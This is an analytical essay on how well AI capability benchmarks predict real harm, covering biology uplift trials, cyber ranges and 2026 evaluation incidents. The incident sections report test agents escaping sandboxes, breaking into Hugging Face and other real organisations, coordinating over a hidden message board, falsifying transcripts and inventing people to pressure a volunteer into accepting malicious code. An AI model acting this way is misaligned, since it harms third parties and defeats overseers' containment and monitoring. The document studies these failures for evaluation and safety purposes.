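Shrinkage applies to any imperfect proxy. If evaluators used benchmark scores to predict how much harm each model makes possible, and compared those predictions with a danger limit, they would miss many of the models that are truly over it. They would need to estimate the chance that a model with a given score is over the limit, which requires knowing how much the possible harm varies among models with the same score.

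Several causes of poor fit in the health conversions have close counterparts in AI evaluation. A questionnaire with a floor effect resembles a saturated benchmark. The sudden drop in the EQ-5D resembles the threshold effects that could occur in laboratory work. The HAQ leaves out anxiety, much as a question set leaves out manual skill.

But EQ-5D mappings make the sickest patients look healthier than they are, and benchmarks don't necessarily make the most dangerous models look safer than they are. Shrinkage does make models chosen for being truly dangerous look safer, but misfit could cause errors in either direction. For example, a line fitted to weaker models would overstate the uplift from stronger ones if manual skill became the main obstacle. There is therefore no general reason to adjust high scores upwards.

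AI evaluators also have far less data on severe cases. In Cardiff, about one patient in six had a utility below 0.5, so Rowen and colleagues could measure the errors in the severe range from thousands of answers. Versteegh and colleagues could not fit a severe-range formula with 18 patients, and for AI-assisted epidemics there are no cases at all. Utilities also have a lowest possible value, so a prediction can't be off by more than about 1.6, whereas the damage from an attack has no such limit.

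The cut-offs may be the most useful idea to borrow. Evaluators could state the range of scores over which trials have tested a conversion, and not convert scores outside it. This would stop them from giving a precise estimate for a stronger model based only on weaker ones, though it wouldn't tell them how dangerous the stronger model is.

### Injury rates and the Texas City explosion

In health economics, mild and severe cases are at least on the same scale, and a severe case is often a worse version of a mild one. Industrial accidents show what can happen when mild and severe cases have different causes.

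On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent and formed a cloud of vapour that exploded, killing fifteen people and injuring about 180. BP had been judging safety at its US refineries by the rate of personal injuries, which had been falling.

In its January 2007 report, an independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker distinguished personal safety (accidents such as falls and vehicle collisions) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions). The panel concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable.

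Handrails and protective clothing can reduce the injury rate without making a tower less likely to overflow. Even a complete record of a refinery's sprained ankles over decades, fitted with the best available mixture model, would be of little use for predicting explosions. That requires information about the causes of explosions, such as whether level gauges work and whether operators follow the start-up procedure. The panel therefore recommended that BP develop separate indicators for process safety.

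One explosion doesn't prove that injury rates and major accidents are unrelated. Careless management might increase both, in which case refineries with many injuries would also have more explosions on average. But BP lacked evidence that the relationship was strong enough to rely on.

The closest parallel in AI is a general safety score that counts frequent, mild failures. A developer can train a chatbot to stop insulting users without changing how much it could help someone grow a virus. If the score improves, the developer may feel safer for the same reason BP did.

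The comparison is less damaging to tests of specific dangerous skills. Falls don't cause refinery explosions, but knowing how to rescue a failed virus culture could contribute to an engineered epidemic. A high VCT score is therefore a good reason to worry. A low score gives no information about other sources of risk, just as a working gauge on the tower gives none about the valves, the vent or the people running the unit.

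## Do high scores carry over to the laboratory?

Two studies published in February 2026 tested how much AI models help novices with biology. Both compared people who had AI models and the internet with people who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Active Site trial, in which novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

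| | On a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | In a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| AI models | Mid-2025, with safeguards | Mid-2025, without safety classifiers |
| Main measure | Share of answers correct | Share who completed three core tasks |
| Result with internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
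| Result with AI models | About 17% | 5.2% |

Models roughly tripled accuracy on the computer problems. In the laboratory, slightly fewer people finished with models than without them.

### On a computer

Zhang and colleagues write in their abstract that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This overstates the gain, because 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, an essay critical of the study, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%. That is a 3.4-fold increase, while the odds rose about fourfold, from 5/95 to 17/83.

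The odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies differ more when accuracy is higher. If novices had been right half the time without models, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant 81% accuracy with models, which is only 1.6 times as high.

Strict marking explains some of the low accuracy. On the VCT and two similar question sets, people had to pick every correct statement from a list and no incorrect ones. Someone guessing at random on a list of four statements would be right 1 time in 16.

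The results on the six question sets also depend on only ten of the 57 participants, however many questions they answered. These ten had no science background and alternated between tasks with and without models. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each.

Novices with models scored higher than experts on three of the four question sets that both groups took. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues describe the novices' time as ample, so extra time may explain some of the novices' advantage.

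Models working alone often beat novices who were using models. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts scored 22% on the VCT, novices with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%. The latest models are newer than most of those the novices used, which exaggerates the gap. But Zhang and colleagues compared novices with models from the time of the study, and concluded that people weren't getting the best available help from the models. A model's own score can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve with it, even before any laboratory work begins.

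Researchers have found a similar gap in medicine. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), nearly 1,300 people read scenarios written by doctors, then tried to identify the illness and decide where to seek help. Those who used AI models made no better decisions than those who used web searches or their own judgement, although such models excel at standard tests of medical knowledge. Participants often didn't know what information to give the model, and its answers mixed good advice with bad.

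Models didn't help on everything in the biology study either. They brought no clear gain on a long virology task that asked participants to solve an expert-level design problem. This may be partly because everyone received the key research paper behind the task, which left less for a model to add, while the models had to find the relevant literature themselves. A long design problem is closer to what an attacker would face than a set of exam questions, so the uncertainty about this task is a serious gap in the study.

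### In a laboratory

Hong and colleagues describe earlier public laboratory studies as rare, and as either very short or limited to at most ten participants. One was a pilot at Los Alamos in which novices attempted a laboratory procedure lasting several days. Its researchers distinguished the ability to describe a procedure from the ability to carry it out. A pilot can show whether a study design works, but it has too few participants to estimate uplift with any precision. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) reports that Los Alamos had also been working with OpenAI on how people use AI in biological research.

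The Active Site trial was much larger. Its researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with a list of goals but no instructions for reaching them.

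The trial used three core tasks as a proxy for making a virus from scratch: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three as the main outcome, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. These precautions matter because the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include companies that sell the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board.

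Four people with models completed all three tasks, as did five people with only the internet. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine completions, two more successes in either group would have changed the ratio considerably.

### How the effect changes with the measure

The results look different for single tasks. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives these success rates.

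| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest difference was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at this task, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. However, they made several comparisons and used one-sided tests, both of which make it easier to find a significant difference.

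Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with AI models than in the group without them. (Active Site's summary counts 17 steps, with a higher rate at 16.) The steps aren't independent, because someone who never starts a task misses all its steps, so a lead at the start of a task tends to reappear at each later step. The 21 leads are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if each step were an independent coin toss, in which case at least 21 leads would occur by chance about once in 180,000 times. A statistical model that allows for the dependence gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI models helped people get further.

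Even within a single task, whether models appear to help novices can depend on which step is measured. In assembling DNA, novices with models were ahead at every step except the last, where they fell slightly behind. In producing the virus, they were slightly less likely to reach an intermediate milestone that the researchers had set in advance, but more likely to finish.

Completion is the closer measure of harm, since an attacker with half a virus can't start an epidemic. The steps provide more data, because far more people reached them, and people who got further in eight weeks might have finished given six months. Neither measure is wrong, but a benchmark calibrated against the steps would suggest that models help, and calibrating it against completions would suggest no difference.

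Hong and colleagues fitted another statistical model to the data from all five tasks, treating the tasks as related and allowing for differences in people's skill. They estimated that AI models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of at least some benefit. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a result from their registered plan.

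The average effect also doesn't show how much the models helped the few able people who seem to account for many of the successes. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who succeeded at both the DNA task and the virus task had completed the core sequence. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 3% of people with models (16% × 18%) and 2% of the others (18% × 12%) would have completed both. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. Only nine people completed the sequence, which is too few to study separately.

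### What the trial rules out

The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for these models, tasks and participants. By a rough calculation from the completions, the 95% range for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 in favour of the group with models. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, had based his risk model on a hypothetical rise of 10 points among science graduates. The trial found no sign of a rise that large, although his scenario involved a harder virus and had no eight-week limit.

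The trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect.

The models are also out of date. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and could use GPT-5 only towards the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, especially with tools built around them for laboratory work.

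The participants were all novices, so the trial did not measure the effect on people with training. They may benefit more, because they can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer.

In other respects, the study made the work easier than an attack would be. Participants had an equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain materials from outside, and did not have to combine the tasks into one procedure. Even someone who completed all three core tasks had not shown that they could set up a laboratory or make a dangerous virus.

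### Why the models helped so little

Only about one person in sixteen completed the core tasks, with or without models. Any explanation has to account for both why so few people succeeded and why models didn't raise the number.

A lack of hands-on skill could explain the low success in both groups. Participants in each group named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows movements that text can't easily describe. This fits the sceptics' argument about tacit knowledge. But Hong and colleagues had also expected growing cells to be difficult because it takes manual skill, and more than half of the internet group managed it. Models also seemed to help most with that task. Manual skill is evidently a bigger obstacle in some tasks than in others, and a text-based model can sometimes help people overcome it.

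Participants may also have used the models badly. On average they sent 23 prompts a day, but some hardly used the models, and 40% never uploaded a photograph. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but better use might still have helped, because the estimate is imprecise and people may have asked for more help when they were struggling. Between the second and the eighth week, people with models became less convinced that the models had helped them, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

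A third possibility is that the advice was wrong. Joe Torres, another senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often gave quick answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the right ones about as often.

SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later examined the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on choosing the right materials and method for the DNA task, which participants could do entirely on a computer before starting the laboratory work.

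The original trial report counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 succeeded, so almost four in five seemed to have failed at the laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the notebooks that many of these people had requested several options, some of them wrong, and then used a wrong combination. Only 33 of the 60 used the correct materials in their last attempt, and four of those chose the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

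If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, 25 of the 77 people with models would have completed the DNA task, about twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Better plans for this task would also have had a limited effect on the main outcome. Only 18% of the group produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed the core sequence unless the time saved had let more people produce it.

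The internet group had no AI advice and succeeded at the DNA task about as often as the group with a model, so wrong advice can't explain why the internet group did poorly. It can explain why having a model helped so little with that task. A novice needs a good plan to succeed in the laboratory, but may still fail with one.

The finding is a bigger problem for benchmarks than a lack of manual skill, because question sets are supposed to cover problems like choosing materials from a list. Sceptics have long argued that they leave out laboratory work. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on a benchmark of similar DNA problems. But novices have to write the question themselves, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse with poor prompts than newer models do. Poor use and wrong advice may therefore be parts of the same problem,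 because a vague question makes a bad answer more likely and a novice is less able to recognise one.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. SecureBio has an interest in showing that a model's knowledge matters, but the counts come from notebooks that other researchers can recheck. The study identifies where advice failed, which is part of what SecureBio's correlates-of-uplift proposal requires.

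As of late 2026, no research group has published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports that the earlier Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, compared with about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two benchmarks. METR considers a shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than money. It expects later trials to be faster because researchers have learned how to organise them.

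### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete the core tasks. The table shows the median predictions.

| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
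| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The median prediction for people with models was too high for bad luck to explain the error. If each of the 77 had had a 27% chance of success, four or fewer would have succeeded in about one in a million trials.

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual success rates. Their two medians imply that models would make success 1.3 times as likely, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. Hong and colleagues later used a statistical model to estimate a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, with a wide range (0.69 to 2.35). The virologists may therefore have overestimated what beginners can do in a laboratory while judging the models' contribution fairly well, but with 17 virologists and one trial, this could be a coincidence.

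Three months later, Parry and colleagues asked the forecasters to predict the results of repeating the trial with newer models. The forecasters now expected 7% of people with models to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, which gives some reason to expect a larger improvement. A repeat trial with 2026 models would show whether the forecasters had become too cautious after overestimating the 2025 models.

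### From laboratory success to an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked how different trial results would affect the risk of a human-caused outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. Respondents imagined that the researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and that a certain share of people with models completed the core tasks.

| Hypothetical success with models | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
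|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in novices' success rate roughly doubles the estimated risk, and a tenfold rise roughly quadruples it. The three estimates lie almost on a straight line, and extending it to a success rate of zero gives a risk of about 0.2%. Taken literally, this means most of the present risk in these forecasts would remain even if no novice could complete the tasks. That is plausible, since trained scientists could also cause an outbreak, by accident or on purpose. But the figures are medians of many forecasters' answers, so perhaps none of them reasoned this way.

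Most respondents thought success at the core tasks would be strongly related to the ability to make an influenza virus. They thought it would be less strongly related to outbreaks, which also depend on whether someone wants to cause harm and whether the virus spreads. So even a perfect trial of laboratory skill would only be a proxy for the risk of an outbreak.

The forecasters treated the real laboratory results as only weak evidence about outbreak risk. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of that risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, although people using models had succeeded less than a fifth as often as the median forecaster had predicted. The forecasters' estimates of whether novices could make a virus fell by much more.

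The forecasters' initial disagreement was far larger than any of these changes. A quarter of them had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's estimates as well as the trial results, so some of the new agreement may have come from people adjusting their estimates towards those of their colleagues.

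## Do cyber scores predict what happens on real systems?

Unlike estimates of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic, estimates of cyber risk can already be compared with real cases. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems while evaluators were testing the agents. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders, whereas SaferAI's risk model and most others concern criminals who use AI on purpose.

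### From puzzles to live systems

AISI tests hacking ability at several levels of realism. The simplest tests are puzzles like those in Cybench. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could solve any expert-level puzzles before April 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced a year later, solved them 73% of the time.

Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, which is why some experts in SaferAI's Cybench pilot doubted that puzzle scores matter much for real attacks. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack that ends in the full takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model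 to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, and three with anywhere from 7% to 65%.

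The newer version also completed AISI's other range, an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had never done. AISI had cautioned in April that the earlier failure didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary computer network that came first. Anyone who had ruled out such attacks because of the low score would have had to reconsider by May.

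Puzzle scores don't reliably predict range results either. AISI found that an open-weight model, which anyone can download, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. The puzzles also barely distinguish between the best models now. Six of the puzzles would take a human expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

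Live systems are the most realistic level of testing. The ranges have no defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, and the model starts with network access that a real attacker would have to obtain. In April AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but that the tests couldn't show whether it could attack well-defended ones. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, models searched the institute's own cloud platform for configuration mistakes. The platform is real, but the models had the owner's permission, and finding a mistake is only a small part of an attack.

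### The arithmetic of consecutive steps

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each step, whatever happened before, and its attempt ends at the first failure. Its chance of completing all 32 steps is then *p*³².

| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |

Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% adds fewer than seven steps to the average number completed, but makes a complete attack more than five times as likely. Models can therefore improve steadily on individual tasks for years, then go from almost never completing an attack to completing one in half their attempts within a generation or two.

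AISI's averages allow a rough check of the formula. Under these assumptions, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps to about 97.6%. The formula then gives Opus 4.6 a 22% chance of completing the attack and Mythos Preview a 46% chance. In ten attempts each, Opus 4.6 never completed it and Mythos Preview completed it three times. Both results are lower than the formula suggests, but with so few attempts either could be chance. Someone who counted only complete attacks would have seen only failures before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway.

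Real attacks break the assumptions in several ways. For one, some steps are much harder than others. A model that always completed the first 22 steps but never the 23rd would also average 22 without ever finishing the attack. Evaluators could find such an obstacle by recording where each attempt ends.

Agents can also retry. If a model succeeds at each step 70% of the time and gets only one try per step, its chance of completing all 32 steps is about 1 in 90,000. Three independent tries would raise its success rate per step to 97.3% and its chance of finishing to 42%. This may partly explain why AISI found that models kept getting further when allowed to process more text, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). An attacker with a larger budget might do better than the score suggests.

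Defenders, by contrast, lower an attack's chance of success. If each step carried a 3% chance that someone noticed and shut the attacker out, an attack that succeeds 52% of the time on the undefended range would succeed about 20% of the time. Noisy retries would make detection more likely, so persistence that raises a score on the range could lower the success rate on a monitored network.

An incomplete cyberattack can still do harm, unlike an incomplete virus. A hacker who gets halfway through a company's network may already have copied its passwords. The average number of steps completed is therefore more closely related to harm for cyberattacks than the equivalent measure was in the laboratory trial.

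### Tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program. The agents ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its customers' models, in a sandbox meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI had provided inside the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

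OpenAI says in its technical report that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access to several groups of servers. An internal research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would check how they got them. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did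 not help them.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, and to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts they had to rely on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of these transcripts, so the numbers are approximate.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator.

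These attacks needed little skill, because the models used basic techniques against weak passwords and unprotected systems. In one run, a model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 real targets until it found a company it could break into. An agent on the open internet can look for the easiest target instead of having to attack the one a benchmark sets, so a modest capability score is poor evidence that it can't break into anything.

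AISI had its own incident later in July. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code into a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But it says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

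AISI had given the agents in its test internet access to download tools, so, unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not break out of anything. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

### What a model can do and what it does

Capability scores measure what a model can do when a tester asks it to. Whether an agent attacks a bystander also depends on its conduct (what it chooses to do when its instructions leave the choice open) and on containment (whether it can reach the bystander).

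After the breach, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise outside infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT customers get, although its underlying abilities stay the same. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it designed the test already knowing what to look for. But even a much smaller effect would mean that two copies of a model with the same capability score could pose very different risks.

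Whether a task had been solved before also mattered. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. A capability test counts an unsolved task as a failure, which might reassure the evaluator, but in this case the agents were most likely to start looking for a way out on the unsolved tasks.

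Anthropic's three models also behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, realised it was attacking a real company and continued, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 considered whether its environment was real, wrongly decided it was a simulation, and published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The newest, an internal research model, stopped once it concluded its target was real. Opus 4.7 had the most serious impact, though it was also the least capable of the three if newer models are more capable. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison.

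In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. These rates are less precise than they look, because one agent left instructions that later agents found and followed. Mistakes in some of AISI's task prompts also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. But some agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

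An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests, and 1% of them accidentally have internet access. In 20% of those, the agent tries to break into an outside system, and 30% of these attempts succeed. That makes 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 60 breaches. A more capable model that succeeded in 60% of its attempts would cause 120. Instructions that made attempts a hundred times rarer would cut that to about one, and removing the accidental internet access would prevent all of them.

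However, the factors are not independent, because a sufficiently capable agent can restore the connection itself, as OpenAI's agents did. OpenAI had also trained the internal model to persist at difficult tasks, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board when they could reason for longer. Persistence probably also raises scores on hard benchmarks, so training that improves capability can also make conduct worse and containment harder. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments.

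The number of agents also matters. AISI's range results describe one agent working alone. If each of 700 independent agents had a 1% chance of breaking through, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 99.9%. OpenAI's agents also shared what they found, so no single agent had to complete the whole attack.

Evaluators can find much of this by reading the record of what an agent did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that a coding agent that fails because of a small typing error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting a large part of a project. They also list cases of agents raising their scores by finding the answers to hacking puzzles in online blogs. Reading the record can therefore reveal both inflated capability scores and damaging behavior that the scores don't measure.

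What a model does unprompted matters less when a person directs the attack. A criminal supplies the intention and the instructions, so the risk depends mainly on what the model can do and whether its safeguards can stop it from helping. The 2026 incidents therefore cast less doubt on using capability scores to predict deliberate misuse than on using them to predict what agents will do unprompted.

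### What earlier scores had indicated

The scores gave a fair idea of what was becoming possible. AISI concluded in April that a leading model could attack small and weakly defended networks. That closely matches the incidents Anthropic later found in its own records, the earliest of which also dates from April. In May AISI wrote that the pace of improvement pointed to tangible risks for British organisations "in the coming months", and the attack on Hugging Face came two months later.

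If anything, the trend in scores understated how fast models were improving at hacking. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did considerably better than that trend predicted. It was right to treat the rising scores as a reason to strengthen security, without trying to turn them into a probability.

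The Hugging Face attack also bears on the question AISI had left open about well-defended systems. OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as hardened, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in them. But hundreds of agents were working together, and AISI had not reported on the model that did most of the work, so the attack doesn't show what Mythos Preview could have done alone.

Knowing the scores did not help specialists anticipate what the agents would do. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) lists five things she got wrong at the start of the investigation: the number of agents, how much they communicated, what they wanted, their willingness to sacrifice their own tasks for the group, and their efforts to falsify records. Most of these concern conduct, and no puzzle or range score measures any of the five. AISI had run the puzzles and ranges itself but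 did not expect agents in its own test to target real people. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough.

Smaller incidents would have been a better guide than cyber scores. In May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed that the company's agents were leaving one another messages and getting around limits on internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but they were advised that they didn't need to stop it. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software they later used to escape. It fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings. Kirgis and colleagues had also cited earlier research in which web-browsing agents visited Hugging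 Face to look at the datasets behind the benchmarks they were taking.

OpenAI says that monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it had not applied this monitoring to these tests. The estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that models' behavior shows measurable signs before serious harm occurs.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports an argument from sceptics of the warnings that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This counts against treating a high score as a prediction of disaster, but it is weak evidence that the scores are meaningless. Developers usually release models with filters against hacking, and criminals need time to learn how to use the models. The worst outcome might also be too rare to appear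 within a few months, even if the risk had risen a great deal.

Three groups of incidents can't show how strongly scores and harm are related. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so other incidents may have gone undetected. The incidents also mostly involve leading models that testers had deliberately run without safeguards. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to compare what weaker and stronger models do in the same environment, with the same instructions and gaps in containment.

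To test whether scores predict criminal attacks, researchers would need to compare available models' scores with several years of attack records, allowing for changes in defences and in how often victims report incidents. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. AISI plans to track how AI-enabled attack techniques perform on real systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, breaking out of test environments or faking results, and wants companies to record such cases systematically. Those records would give an incident rate only if the companies also reported how many runs they examined, as Anthropic and AISI did.

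## Can rare failures be forecast from a small test?

Anthropic searched a large number of its cyber test runs and found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of finding none. Developers often have to judge a model from a test that small before the public sends it many millions of queries. Predictions fitted to average results are poorly suited to this, partly because of shrinkage, which pulls predictions toward the average. Some researchers instead measure how close each test query comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the closest cases. This work addresses how rare failures are, not how much harm they cause.

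### The limit of counting

If a model fails with probability *p* on each query, the chance of no failures in *n* queries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 queries without a failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Over ten million queries, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures, and one in a million would mean ten. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about three million queries without a failure.

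Counting passes and failures also discards information about how likely a model is to fail on each request. If a model refuses a harmful request, the evaluator records a pass, whether the model would refuse every time or comply once in a thousand attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate when it gave only its most likely answer, but reached 64% after 10,000 answers.

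### From near misses to a forecast

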